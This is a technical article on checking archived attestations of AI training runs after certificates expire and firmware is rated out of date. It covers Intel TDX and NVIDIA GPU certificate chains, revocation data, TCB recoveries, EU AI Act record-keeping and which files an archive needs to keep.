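# Verifying archived attestations of AI training after certificates expire and firmware is found flawed

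## Training attestations and the question of checking them years later

A training attestation is a signed record of a machine-learning training run. It identifies the firmware and software that ran on the machines and links them to the hash of the resulting model, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the model file changes. The developer can show the record to someone who was not in the data centre and has no reason to take the developer's word, such as a customer, or a regulator who wants to know whether the model on sale came from the declared training data.

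The signature comes from hardware. A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory the processor shields from the rest of the host, including the cloud provider's management software. Intel sells the technology as Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP. Some NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100 and B200, have a matching confidential mode.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a design for attesting work on large generative models, describes how a TDX machine produces attestation evidence. When a virtual machine starts, Intel's TDX module measures (hashes) its image. Later, software inside the virtual machine requests a report and supplies data of its own choosing to include in it. The processor authenticates the report with a key that no software can read. A separate Intel component, the quoting enclave, checks this authentication and signs the report's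 contents with a key whose signatures outsiders can verify. Intel calls the signed evidence a quote.

The field for freely chosen data makes a training attestation possible because the training software can put the hash of the saved model there. The chip's signature shows that a virtual machine with a certain measurement put a certain hash into the field. The chip does not check the training, so whether the hash belongs to a model with the declared history depends on the measured software working correctly.

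### Who does what

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the Internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), better known as RFC 9334, divides the work into roles, five of which matter here.

| Role | Task | In a training run on Intel and NVIDIA hardware |
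|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The confidential virtual machine and its GPUs |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can measure and sign properly, often with a certificate for its key | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | Intel and NVIDIA for firmware and drivers; whoever built the training image for the image |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with all this under a policy, and issues a verdict | A service run by Intel, NVIDIA or a third party |
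| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | A customer, an auditor, a regulator |

The comparison is called appraisal, and the verdict, which the verifier usually signs, is called the attestation result. NVIDIA publishes its reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). Intel signs a list that gives each combination of firmware versions a status, such as UpToDate or OutOfDate. The status describes the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the attestation to be trustworthy. Vendor-signed data of this kind is called collateral, as are the certificates and the revocation data, which show whether a certificate should still be trusted.

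Intel and NVIDIA each make chips, publish the values expected in an attestation and run verification services, so a verifier who doubts the vendor has few alternatives.

RFC 9334 also describes two ways for the verdict to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and presents that result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The choice of model determines what the relying party has in its files afterwards. Under the passport model it has only the verdict, which nobody can re-appraise without the evidence behind it.

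### An ordinary live check

Intel (2026) documents a current version of the check, which uses Intel's hosted verifier, Intel Trust Authority, and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The check begins with a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. Client software collects a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a report for each GPU, up to eight in one request, and sends everything to Intel. Intel's service verifies the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA.

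NVIDIA's service then checks that each report's nonce matches and that the signature and certificates are valid. It checks the certificates' current revocation status through OCSP, a protocol for querying the status of single certificates. It also fetches the RIMs for the GPU's driver and firmware and compares the report's measurements against them. If every check passes, it returns a signed token, which Intel's service verifies and embeds in its own token. The relying party then applies its policy to Intel's token.

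Much of this depends on a remote server responding at that moment. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no token. Intel also warns that the nonce may expire during a long delay. Intel supports a local GPU verifier, but it still gets its RIMs and certificate status from NVIDIA.

Intel's sample token is valid for 300 seconds. It contains hashes of the quote and of Intel's collateral, but not the documents themselves. The GPUs in the sample pass, but the TDX platform has the status OutOfDate, and the token lists the numbers of six security advisories. This is a correct verification with an unfavourable result, and the relying party must decide whether an OutOfDate machine is good enough.

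### What the nonce proves, and to whom

The nonce is used in place of a clock. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways to date evidence: a signed timestamp from a trustworthy clock, a nonce, or an "epoch ID" that a central distributor sends to all parties at intervals. They note that in many confidential environments the only clock is outside the protected boundary, so the protected software cannot trust it.

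With a nonce the verifier needs no clock but its own. Once it sees its number come back under the chip's signature, it knows that the signing happened after it generated the number. It also knows when the reply arrived. So it can write

time the nonce was generated < time of signing < time the reply arrived

and in a live check the two ends lie close together. Birkholz and colleagues still call the resulting date rough. The nonce dates the signature, and the values under the signature may be older: a device can store its start-up measurements and sign them only when a nonce reaches it.

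For freshness under RFC 9334, the evidence should reflect the attester's latest state, and the verifier should also have used the latest policy, endorsements and reference values. Both conditions concern the present. Once the verifier has produced its result, it can delete the quote without losing anything the live check needs.

An auditor who receives the same quote six years later did not choose the nonce and cannot tell when anyone did. The quote cannot be older than the firmware it reports, but that loose lower bound is the only one left. The upper bound is now the day the file reached the auditor. The auditor lacks proof of existence, meaning evidence that the quote already existed at a given date, and the nonce cannot provide it to anyone who was not part of the original exchange.

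The PAL\*M design has a version of this problem. Its verifier takes no part in the run, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp instead of using a nonce. That gives the quote a readable date, but anyone with a working machine could compute the challenge for last March and have the chip sign it today, so a verifier can trust the date only as far as it trusts whoever chose the timestamp.

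### What existing systems record

Three recent designs apply all this to machine learning. They differ in what they put under the signature.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) covers a model's life from data preparation to deployment. A client program hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage of the pipeline. Each stage runs in a confidential environment, and at the end the client signs a statement of the inputs, the outputs and the state of the system. Each statement includes the hashes of the statements for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the finished model back to the raw data. The statements go into a transparency log, a public append-only record whose operator cannot change an entry undetected. The prototype fine-tuned two small language models with a training overhead under 8%. It attests only the CPU side, and *Atlas* leaves GPU attestation to later hardware.

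PAL\*M fills that gap and goes into more detail about training itself. Its "proof of training" covers hashes of the training data, the model architecture, the training settings, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units for the model) and the finished model, plus the GPU's own attestation token. The data are the awkward part. A large dataset does not fit in protected memory, so the software reads records from an untrusted disk in random order, and the host could swap a record between the hashing and the use. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of reading, together with its index, and multiplies the results:

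H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod p

Here dᵢ is the i-th record, h is a hash function and p is a 2048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so sampling the records randomly doesn't affect the result, and including the index makes it possible to detect a host that returns the wrong record. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, using a single H100. The run took about seven hours, of which measurements took up 5.6% with the data on disk and 0.014% with the data in memory. This overhead was small, but the test was far smaller than a six-month run on thousands of GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

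EVOLVE, from part of the same team, addresses a different weakness. A quote describes how the virtual machine started and includes any data the software later supplied, but it doesn't show whether an attacker corrupted the software in between. EVOLVE, described in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), routes the program's indirect function calls and its memory writes, except those to its own stack, through a small monitor. The monitor keeps four flags: the operation began, it finished, no forbidden write occurred and no forbidden call occurred. The quote includes these flags along with the input, the output and the verifier's nonce. So far EVOLVE covers only inference with small classifiers on a CPU, the largest about 29 megabytes. Nobody has attested a training run with it, and its monitor cannot detect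 writes that happen on a GPU.

None of the three papers explains how to check its record after the certificates expire. Atlas comes closest, since its log keeps the signed statements and expected values where a later verifier can find them, but it gives no rules for judging a signature whose certificate has lapsed. Its tokens also have expiry times. All three papers assume the platform can be trusted. Spoczynski and colleagues, for instance, assume hardware without known vulnerabilities, which is reasonable on the day of the run but much less so ten years later. Long-term validation, though, was not the problem these papers set out to solve.

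### Who checks late, and how late

PAL\*M names regulators and customers as its verifiers, and Atlas adds model vendors and users. Any of them might first check an attestation long after the training run, without having chosen a nonce during it. A regulator may start investigating only after an incident, and a company that buys a model or its developer will want to examine the model's history.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act is the clearest legal yardstick for the length of time involved. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep certain documents available to national authorities until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Providers are roughly the organisations that develop such a system, or have one developed, and offer or use it under their own name. A company that trains a general-purpose model but offers no high-risk system falls outside this article.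 Providers that are financial institutions keep the technical documentation among the records that financial services law already requires.

Article 18 lists the technical documentation, the documentation of the quality management system, the changes approved by notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess conformity), those bodies' decisions, and the EU declaration of conformity. It does not mention attestations, so a quote would come under the ten-year rule only if the provider included it in one of these, most naturally the technical documentation.

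The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act, such as those for recruitment or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products already under EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duty, according to the law firm Cooley. The earlier date for the stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

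The ten years run from the date the system goes on the market, which is after training. Suppose a provider trains a model from January to June 2028 and puts the system on the market in January 2029. An authority could ask for the file until January 2039, when the first quotes of the run would be eleven years old. Intel's sample token, from June 2026, lasted five minutes, and the RIM certificates listed in it expire before the end of 2027.

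### Four questions

Someone who opens such a file has four things to find out:

1. Did a genuine chip sign this?
2. Did it exist at the claimed date?
3. Was the platform considered sound then?
4. Is it considered sound now?

A live check hardly needs to distinguish between these four, because the evidence is signed and checked on the same day. Years later, each requires its own material. The first requires the signature and a chain of certificates up to the vendor, some of which will have expired. The second requires a witness outside the developer's control. For the third, the checker judges the evidence by the collateral and policy in force when the chip signed it (a contemporaneous appraisal). For the fourth, the checker judges it by everything known on the day of the check (a hindsight appraisal).

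These questions can have different answers for the same quote. Suppose a training run used fully patched machines, and a year later the vendor fixes a flaw, raises its version numbers and rates the old firmware out of date (a TCB recovery). The answers to the first three questions are still yes, but the answer to the fourth is now no. If the machines were already out of date during the run, the answer to the third question is no, and later patches can't change that answer.

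The questions also depend on one another. If a signing key leaks in 2031, signatures made with it will still verify no matter who holds the key, so a valid signature will no longer show that a chip made it. A quote dated 2028 can still pass the first question, but only if there is good evidence, under the second, that it existed before the leak.

Which answer matters most depends on why someone is asking. An authority that wants to know whether a provider took proper care in 2028 should look mainly to the third answer, since nobody can patch a flaw that hasn't been found. A hospital planning to use the model in 2034 has more reason to care about the fourth, because if the flaw let an attacker tamper with the training run, it did so whether or not the vendor knew about it.

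## Which parts expire, and what must be saved before they do

To check that a genuine chip signed a quote, a verifier follows a chain of signatures from the quote up to the vendor's self-signed root certificate. Each certificate in the chain binds a public key to a name and has a start date and an end date. Most last for years. The other data a verifier needs, such as revocation data and Intel's list of firmware statuses, lasts for weeks or a single day, after which the vendor's servers provide newer versions whose contents may differ. A contemporaneous appraisal in 2038 therefore requires someone to have saved the old versions while they were current.

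### From a TDX quote to Intel's root

According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data-centre operators, the quoting enclave that signs the TDX quote is a small protected program running on SGX, Intel's older enclave technology. This is why certificates that now serve TDX have "SGX" in their names.

The key that signs the quote, called the attestation key, has no certificate. A second enclave vouches for it by signing a statement that the key comes from genuine hardware. For this it uses the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is unique to one processor or one multi-processor machine, and the PCK does have a certificate. Intel (2020), in the specification for these certificates, puts two authorities above it, so the whole chain, from the bottom up, is

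quote → attestation key → PCK certificate → intermediate authority → Intel SGX Root CA

A PCK certificate describes a machine at one patch level. It lists 16 security version numbers (SVNs), counters that Intel raises when it fixes a security flaw in a component, and another number for the enclave that uses the PCK. After updating a machine to fix a flaw, the operator also has to fetch a new PCK certificate, so one machine can need more than one during a six-month run.

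In a second, shorter chain, Intel's root certifies a key that signs the list of firmware statuses, which Intel calls TCB info, and a description of the genuine quoting enclave. The root and the intermediate authorities also publish revocation lists. Intel's manual for its quote verification library lists eight things that the verifier needs besides the quote: the root certificate, two revocation lists, the TCB info, the enclave description, and three signing chains for these.

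The PCK certificate is easy to save because the quotes that Intel's verifier accepts contain the PCK chain. The revocation lists, the TCB info and the enclave's identity are not in the quote, so they have to be saved separately.

### From a GPU report to NVIDIA's root

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a wiki page from the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems. The client software collects a GPU's attestation report and certificate chain at the same time. A verifier follows the chain to NVIDIA's root, checks the signature on the report, and confirms that the firmware identity in the certificate matches the one in the report.

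That covers the GPU's signature but not the values the GPU reported. To check those values, the verifier needs two RIMs, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the firmware the GPU starts from). Each RIM has its own signature and certificate chain, so a single GPU report depends on three chains. The verifier checks the status of the certificates in all three through NVIDIA's OCSP service, which signs its responses with another key whose certificate also expires.

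### How long each link lasts

The figures for Intel's certificates come from its 2020 specification. The figures for NVIDIA's device and RIM certificates come from the sample token that Intel published in June 2026 for a pair of Blackwell GPUs. The OCSP figures come from a sample in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. A sample shows only the dates on one certificate, so NVIDIA may use other lifetimes elsewhere.

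| System | Link | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Attestation key | No certificate; depends on the PCK |
| | PCK certificate (chip) | About 7 years |
| | Intermediate authority | About 15 years |
| | Root | Until 31 December 2049 |
| | TCB signing certificate | About 7 years |
| | TCB info and quoting enclave identity | 30 days from download |
| | Revocation list for PCK certificates | 30 days from download |
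| | Revocation list from the root | A year, in Intel's sample |
| NVIDIA GPU | Device certificate chain | Until 31 December 9999, in the sample |
| | Driver RIM certificate | Until 8 December 2027, in the sample |
| | VBIOS RIM certificate | Until 17 October 2027, in the sample |
| | OCSP response | 24 hours, in the sample |
| | OCSP responder's certificate | 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026, in the sample |
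| AMD SEV-SNP | Chip certificate | 7 years |
| | Intermediate and root | 25 years; to October 2045 for the Milan generation of processors |
| | Revocation list | Until the next-update date on the list |

AMD's chain is the simplest of the three. Each chip certificate is specific to one chip at one firmware version, much like Intel's PCK certificate, and the chain above it has only an intermediate and a root certificate.

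The chip certificates are a problem within ten years or so, but the roots are not. Suppose a training run lasts from January to June 2028 and an authority could request its file until January 2039. A PCK certificate that Intel issued on the first day of the run would expire around January 2035, and one issued when the operator installed the machine would expire sooner. For at least the last four years of the period, an ordinary verifier checking a genuine quote from a genuine chip would therefore find an expired certificate.

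An archivist should read expiry dates from the verification collateral itself and not rely on Intel's manual. *Infrastructure Setup* gives a 30-day period for every piece of collateral, each of which carries its expiry date in a field called nextUpdate. But the sample root revocation list on the same page contains dates that decode to 3 April 2023 and 2 April 2024, almost a year apart.

NVIDIA's device certificate gives its expiry year as 9999, the conventional way to write "no end date", but the certificates above it can still expire. The OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, a specification from a standards body for industrial automation, notes that once the issuing authority's certificate expires, nobody can fully verify the device, even if the device's own certificate has not expired. Intel's sample token gives only one date for the whole device chain, so the dates of the certificates above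 the GPU have to come from the certificates themselves.

The RIM certificates expire first. Those in the sample had 16 to 18 months left when Intel published it. The measurements in a RIM do not change when its certificate expires, but a verifier that follows the usual rules will no longer accept the RIM.

Revocation responses expire even sooner. NVIDIA's sample response reports the status "good" at 05:56 GMT on 11 September 2024 and lists the next update for 05:56 the following day. The responder certificate used to verify its signature expires on 31 October 2026. An extension exempts that certificate from revocation checks, so it has no revocation data to save.

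### What verifiers do when something has expired

Intel's verification library reports expiry separately from its verdict on the quote. The function returns a code that shows whether the check ran properly, a verdict such as OK, OUT_OF_DATE or REVOKED, and an expiry value that is zero only if none of the collateral had expired. According to Intel's manual, callers who need strict compliance should accept a quote only if the check ran successfully, the verdict is OK and the expiry value is zero. Callers can be less strict. Intel (2023) states, in an article on grace periods for operators who are slow to patch, that the library can accept expired collateral and that callers can ignore the expiry value as needed.

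An auditor who ignores the expiry warning on an old quote can't tell whether the collateral lapsed two days before the run or eight years after it, because both produce the same warning. It is better to test the collateral against a past date. The function has no clock of its own, so the caller supplies both the collateral and the date. Intel expects this date to be either a trusted current time or a "hardcoded threshold date", meaning a fixed date written into the software. A hardcoded date is in the past soon after the software ships, so the function must be able to work with past dates. An auditor should therefore be able to pass in 15 March 2028, together with the collateral saved that month, and get an expiry value of zero.

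Intel does not present this as a way to appraise archived quotes, and its manual gives no procedure for doing so. Anyone planning to depend on it should try it on quotes whose status they already know. Two details deserve care:

- The documented test is for expiry. Collateral from 2031 has not expired on a date in 2028, so the auditor should check separately that Intel had already issued each file by the chosen date.
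- The collateral argument is optional. If the caller leaves it empty, the library tries to fetch the collateral itself, and what it gets will normally be today's. An auditor who forgets to supply the saved files could end up judging a 2028 quote by 2038 data without any error message.

The library can also run inside an enclave, which then produces a report on the check. The report covers a hash of the quote, the chosen date, the expiry value and the verdict, so nobody can later claim that the check used another date. It protects the auditor from tampering on the auditor's own computer, but it is no use as a document to file because only software on the same machine can verify it.

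If the developer chooses the date as of which a quote is verified, it can pick one on which every check would pass, so the auditor needs independent proof that the quote existed on that date.

NVIDIA's software is stricter about expiry. The *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that both the software development kit and the local verifier check every certificate's validity period and report an error if one has expired. If the expired certificate belongs to a RIM, the guide tells the user to update to a newer driver or VBIOS with valid certificates. If it belongs to the device, the guide tells the user to find a replacement.

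Updating the driver or replacing the GPU is sensible before starting a job, but it cannot help with a job that finished years ago. A newer driver comes with its own reference integrity manifest (RIM), which will not match the old driver's measurements in the old GPU report. A new GPU also cannot sign a report about what the old one did in 2028.

How much an auditor learns from the failure depends on the format of the result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the reference for what its signed results contain, describes three versions. Version 3 reports the certificate status as valid, expired, invalid or revoked. Version 2 reports only true or false, and the value is true only if the chain is valid, belongs to NVIDIA, and contains no expired or revoked certificate. A false in version 2 could therefore mean that a certificate expired normally or that NVIDIA revoked it after a compromise, which are very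 different findings for an archive.

The GPU check is still possible after expiry, but not with NVIDIA's unmodified tools. The comparison between the report and the RIM does not involve dates, and general certificate software such as OpenSSL can validate a chain as of a chosen time. An auditor would have to combine these two checks, or modify NVIDIA's published verifier code, and then defend the result. It would be far better for NVIDIA to add a date parameter like Intel's.

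### When the vendor closes a service

Unlike certificates, online services have no stated end date, and Intel has already closed one that a whole class of attestations depended on.

SGX originally used a signature scheme called EPID, which kept individual machines anonymous. Intel's article on grace periods explains that to check an EPID quote, a relying party had to send it to Intel's attestation service, which replied with the machine's status. Intel discontinued all API versions of that service on 2 April 2025. Somebody who filed an EPID quote in 2023 to have it checked later can no longer send it to the service, but if they also saved the service's signed reply, they still have its record of the machine's status.

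TDX quotes are in a better position because the relying party can download the collateral and verify them on its own computer, so it needs Intel's servers only to supply the collateral. That supply changes as processors age, and Intel retires them in two stages. Intel first ends general updates for a product, after which it may offer extended servicing for a fee. At the later End of Servicing Lifetime date, Intel stops assessing the product for vulnerabilities. From the next TCB recovery onwards, a platform of that type cannot get a positive result such as UpToDate when checked against the newest TCB info.

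Such a status shows only that Intel has stopped looking for flaws in the processor, but an auditor in 2037 could easily misread it as showing that someone found one. The machine may have had every available patch in 2028, and the TCB info from that time would show this if somebody kept a copy.

An interface can also close while the service behind it continues. *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's community forum, gives 30 April 2026 as the closing date for two old versions of the interface through which verifiers download collateral. Intel had planned to close them in October 2025. Programs written for those versions have to move to version 4, so a verifier preserved unchanged from 2022 may not be able to download collateral. This won't matter if the verifier can read its collateral from a file.

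Verifier software also has a limited life. Intel expects to stop updating the Windows version of its attestation libraries by the end of 2026, while support for Linux continues, according to the Windows software's release notes.

NVIDIA's services are all still running, but access has become more conditional. NVIDIA announced that its RIM, OCSP and remote attestation services would require an API key from 15 August 2025, with free and commercial tiers. The same notice says that requests without a key would be rate-limited, which suggests the key isn't strictly required. Intel's June 2026 documentation still describes it as optional for remote attestation, though strongly recommended. Under the terms in NVIDIA's API documentation, people without an enterprise licence may use the software and services only to develop a confidential computing service. An auditor who wants to use them for a client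 should read those terms first.

If NVIDIA stopped serving the RIM for a 2028 driver, a checker without a saved copy would have validly signed measurements but no reference values to compare them with, even when using a local GPU verifier.

### What the archive must hold

The aim is to save every file a stranger would need to repeat the original appraisal on a computer with no network connection. Repeating the appraisal this way is also the best test of the archive, and the time to do it is during the training run, when the operator can still download any missing files.

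| Item | When to save it |
|---|---|
| Raw TDX quotes and GPU reports, with their nonces | As the client software collects them |
| The data behind any hash in the quote's free field | With each quote |
| Event logs | With each quote |
| Full certificate chains for the chips, the RIMs, the TCB info and the OCSP responder | At the start, and whenever one changes |
| TCB info and quoting enclave identity | At least every 30 days, and after every TCB recovery |
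| Intel's revocation lists | With the TCB info, and again shortly before the chip certificates expire |
| OCSP responses | On every day with a GPU report |
| RIMs for every driver and firmware version in use | Before the run, and at every update |
| Measured software images, with source code and build instructions | Before the run |
| The appraisal policy | Whenever it changes |
| Verifier code, with the libraries it needs | Whenever it changes |

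Some of these are less obvious than the rest.

The free field of a TDX quote holds 64 bytes. That is enough for a hash of the finished model and a nonce, but a developer who wants to attest to more has to put the details in a separate file and include only the file's hash in the quote. If the file is lost, a verifier can still confirm that the virtual machine attested to the hash but can't recover the details from it.

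Event logs solve a similar problem. A TDX virtual machine has four registers for things that happen after it starts, such as the loading of a program. Software cannot write a value into one of them directly. It can only extend the register, and the hardware computes

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the event)

where ‖ joins two strings end to end. At the end of the boot process the register holds a single 48-byte number that depends on every event and their order, and nobody can work backwards from it. The event log lists the individual hashes, usually with a description of each. A checker starts from zero, repeats the computation entry by entry and compares the outcome with the register in the signed quote. The log therefore needs no signature and can sit on ordinary storage. It does need to be complete, because one lost entry spoils the whole computation.

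The same reasoning applies to the software image. A checker can use the image's hash in the quote to confirm that a particular image ran, but only if they have the image. Source code and build instructions matter because a dispute will probably be about what the software did with the training data, which is hard to determine from a disk image. If the build is reproducible, so that the same source always produces the same image, the checker can confirm that the image came from that source without trusting the developer.

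Revocation data are the most tedious to collect and the easiest to lose. To cover every day of a run from 1 January to 30 June 2028, an operator would need at least seven sets of Intel's 30-day collateral and 182 daily OCSP responses for each NVIDIA certificate that the verifier queries. The vendor cannot supply a missing response later, because an OCSP server reports a certificate's status at the time of the query. Its response in 2038 does not show what it would have returned in 2028.

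RFC 5280, the certificate standard that Intel's revocation lists follow, allows an issuer to drop a revoked certificate from the list once that certificate has expired. If Intel revokes a PCK certificate in 2031 and the certificate expires in 2035, a list from 2038 may omit it, and someone with only that list could conclude that it was never revoked. Saving the list again shortly before the chip certificates expire, long after the training run, preserves a record of revocations that later lists may omit.

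NVIDIA's documentation shows how to save an OCSP response to a file with OpenSSL, but the sample command turns off verification of the response and omits the nonce. An archive would do better to verify the signature before storing the response, because a damaged or forged one will be impossible to replace by the time anyone notices.

RIMs are easy to obtain while NVIDIA offers them. An IETF wiki page describes the public service, which lists the available files by name and lets users download them one at a time. The list covers drivers, VBIOS versions, network cards and the switches that connect GPUs, all of which a large training run uses. If the run attests its switches and network cards, the archive needs their RIMs too. NVIDIA separately publishes the certificate chain for RIMs in a newer file format, along with its certificate policies for managing its keys. The policies are also worth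 archiving, because a later dispute may depend on what NVIDIA had committed to do when it issued a certificate.

Verifier code should be saved even when the formats have public documentation, because two versions of a verifier can give different answers about the same quote. According to Intel's release notes, one update made the library return the complete set of relevant security advisories, which implies that earlier versions could leave some out. The notes also show that Intel enlarged its verification enclave to handle long revocation lists. A contemporaneous appraisal should use the verifier version from the time of the run, while a hindsight appraisal is better done with a current version, which can handle later data.

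Someone should obtain a timestamp for each batch of files as it enters the archive, since file system dates prove nothing to an outsider.

### Raw evidence or a signed result

It would be less work to keep only the verifier's signed result and discard the rest. The result is small and readable, and it already includes a verdict.

An attestation result can contain very little information. Most of the fields in NVIDIA's are true or false, recording whether the nonce matched, the signature verified, and the measurements agreed with the RIM. The result includes the driver and VBIOS versions, but not the measurements. In the newer format, the main token contains one overall true-or-false value and a hash of each detailed part, while the details themselves are stored outside it. An archivist who saves only the main token will have the overall result for the GPUs but not the details behind it.

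If NVIDIA discovered in 2031 that one of its RIMs had contained a wrong value, a checker with the raw GPU report could repeat the comparison against a corrected RIM in a few seconds. A checker who had only the result, "success", could not tell whether it would still apply.

Attestation results are also designed to expire. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a common format for results that cover a TDX virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs. Each token in their draft has an expiry time, after which nobody may accept it for processing. That rule suits the format's intended use, which is deciding whether to release a secret to a machine now. They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data with one another over direct links, but GPUs in large training runs do so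 constantly.

Their format is still much better for an archive than a list of passes and failures. It separates the values the machine reported, which the verifier must copy unaltered, from the verifier's own conclusions. The reported values include the TDX platform's measurements and security version numbers, and the conclusions include the number that identifies which edition of Intel's collateral the verifier used. A checker could partly re-appraise such a token by looking up the old version numbers in a later TCB info to see how their status had changed. The checker would have to trust the verifier to have copied the values correctly and checked the chip's signature, because the signature is not in the token. The draft has an optional field for the complete raw evidence. Anyone who expects to need a token in ten years should ask for that field, and should separately save the collateral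 and the policy, which the token identifies but does not include.

Signed results are most valuable when only the vendor's server can check a quote, because the server's signed reply is all that survives after the service closes, as happened with EPID. Unlike raw evidence, a signed result can also show that a verifier outside the developer's control examined the evidence on a stated day and reached a stated verdict. A regulator asking whether a provider took proper care in 2028 would want to know that. A later re-appraisal shows only what a careful verifier could have concluded at the time, not whether anyone checked.

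Intel's token contains a hash of the quote and the time the token was issued. If the archived quote has the same hash, it is the quote Intel appraised, and it existed by the time on the token, provided that Intel's signing key was secure and its clock was right. To confirm this, a checker also needs the certificate chains behind Intel's token and the NVIDIA token inside it, so those chains belong in the archive too.

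## How a TCB recovery changes the verdict on old evidence

An archivist can plan for a certificate's expiry because the certificate contains the date. There is no such date for a change in firmware status, which can come with any TCB recovery, when Intel publishes a new edition of its TCB info. Anyone who checks an old quote against that edition gets the new rating.

Intel aims for two TCB recoveries a year. Recoveries 18 to 21 came slightly faster, in November 2024, May 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. At this pace, a six-month training run will usually span at least one.

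### From a flaw to an OutOfDate rating

Recovery 21 is a fairly simple example, detailed on Intel's page *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, which lists the fixes for each processor.

1. Someone finds a flaw. Here there were several, which let software read or write outside the proper memory bounds in the TDX module.
2. Intel fixes the component and raises its security version number. For 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors, the fixed module was version 1.5.24.
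3. On the day of disclosure, 10 February 2026, Intel publishes its advisories along with new chip (PCK) certificates and new TCB info, in which only versions with the fix are UpToDate.
4. The operator installs the fix, reboots if necessary and downloads the new chip certificate. If the fix changes platform firmware other than the TDX module, the operator also has to register the machine with Intel again.
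5. Verifiers download the new TCB info and use it from then on.

A machine can be rated UpToDate while it has a publicly known flaw, because Intel can disclose a flaw before it begins to enforce the fix. Each entry in TCB info has a date, and an entry loses its UpToDate status if Intel has published advisories since that date and currently enforces their fixes. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed three flaws in TDX module versions up to 1.5.28 on the same Xeon generations and rated one of them high severity, with a possible loss of integrity as well as confidentiality. Recovery 21 had required only version 1.5.24, so a machine could satisfy the newest list then available while running a module with that flaw.

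In a separate advisory for Xeon 6 processors, published the same day, Intel (2026) says that another TCB recovery "is planned" but gives no number or date. Someone making a hindsight appraisal should therefore read both the newest TCB info and the advisories published since.

### Matching a quote against the list

Intel describes the comparison in the documentation for its collateral service. The verifier first reads a processor-model code from the chip certificate and finds the TCB info for that model. From the same certificate, it then takes sixteen version numbers for the platform, s₁ to s₁₆, and one, p, for the enclave that uses the chip's certification key. It takes sixteen more, t₁ to t₁₆, from the TDX report inside the quote.

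TCB info lists combinations of minimum versions, called TCB levels, with the newest first. A quote meets a level L if

sᵢ ≥ Lᵢ for every i, and p ≥ Lₚ, and tⱼ ≥ L′ⱼ for every j

where L′ holds the minimums for the TDX numbers. The verifier goes down the list and takes the status of the first level that the quote meets. If the quote meets none of them, Intel doesn't support that combination. Since every number has to reach its minimum, one old component is enough to lower the status of the whole machine.

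Intel's sample TCB info has two levels, which differ only in the minimum for p. The first level requires at least 11 and has the status UpToDate, while the second requires at least 5 and has the status OutOfDate. A quote with p = 9 whose other versions are high enough fails the first level but meets the second, so it is OutOfDate. With p = 4, it would meet neither.

To see what a recovery does, take a quote with p = 11 and a TDX module number of 2, which is just enough for the first level. Suppose Intel then finds a flaw in the module, raises its number to 3 and publishes a new list:

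| Minimum for p | Minimum for the TDX module | Status before the recovery | Status after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | Not on the list | UpToDate |
| 11 | 2 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 5 | 2 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

The quote fails the new first level because 2 is less than 3. It still meets the second level, whose status has changed to OutOfDate.

For newer TDX modules, whose second TDX number is 1 or higher, the verifier checks the module separately. It leaves the first two TDX numbers out of the main comparison, uses the second to find the module's entry in a separate list, and compares the first with the versions in that entry. The module and the rest of the platform can therefore have different statuses.

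Some statuses lie between UpToDate and OutOfDate. A fully patched machine may still get ConfigurationNeeded because of a hardware setting. For example, Intel lists several SGX advisories that lead to this status if hyper-threading is on. SWHardeningNeeded applies to flaws that only the software inside the protected environment can guard against. Intel's collateral cannot show whether that software includes the protection, so anyone who gets this status when checking old evidence has to look for the protection in the training image's source code.

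### Two verdicts on the same day

Intel publishes each recovery on two tracks. The early track has the new collateral from the day of disclosure. The standard track, which verifiers receive by default, normally gets it twelve months later.

| Recovery | Early track | Standard track | Fix for TDX on 4th and 5th generation Xeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 | None needed |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | New BIOS and TDX module |
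| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 | New TDX module |

On 1 June 2026, the early track was at recovery 21 and the standard track at recovery 19. A quote from a machine with the fixes for recovery 20 but not 21 was therefore OutOfDate on the early track and UpToDate on the standard track. Both verdicts came from correctly signed, unexpired Intel data.

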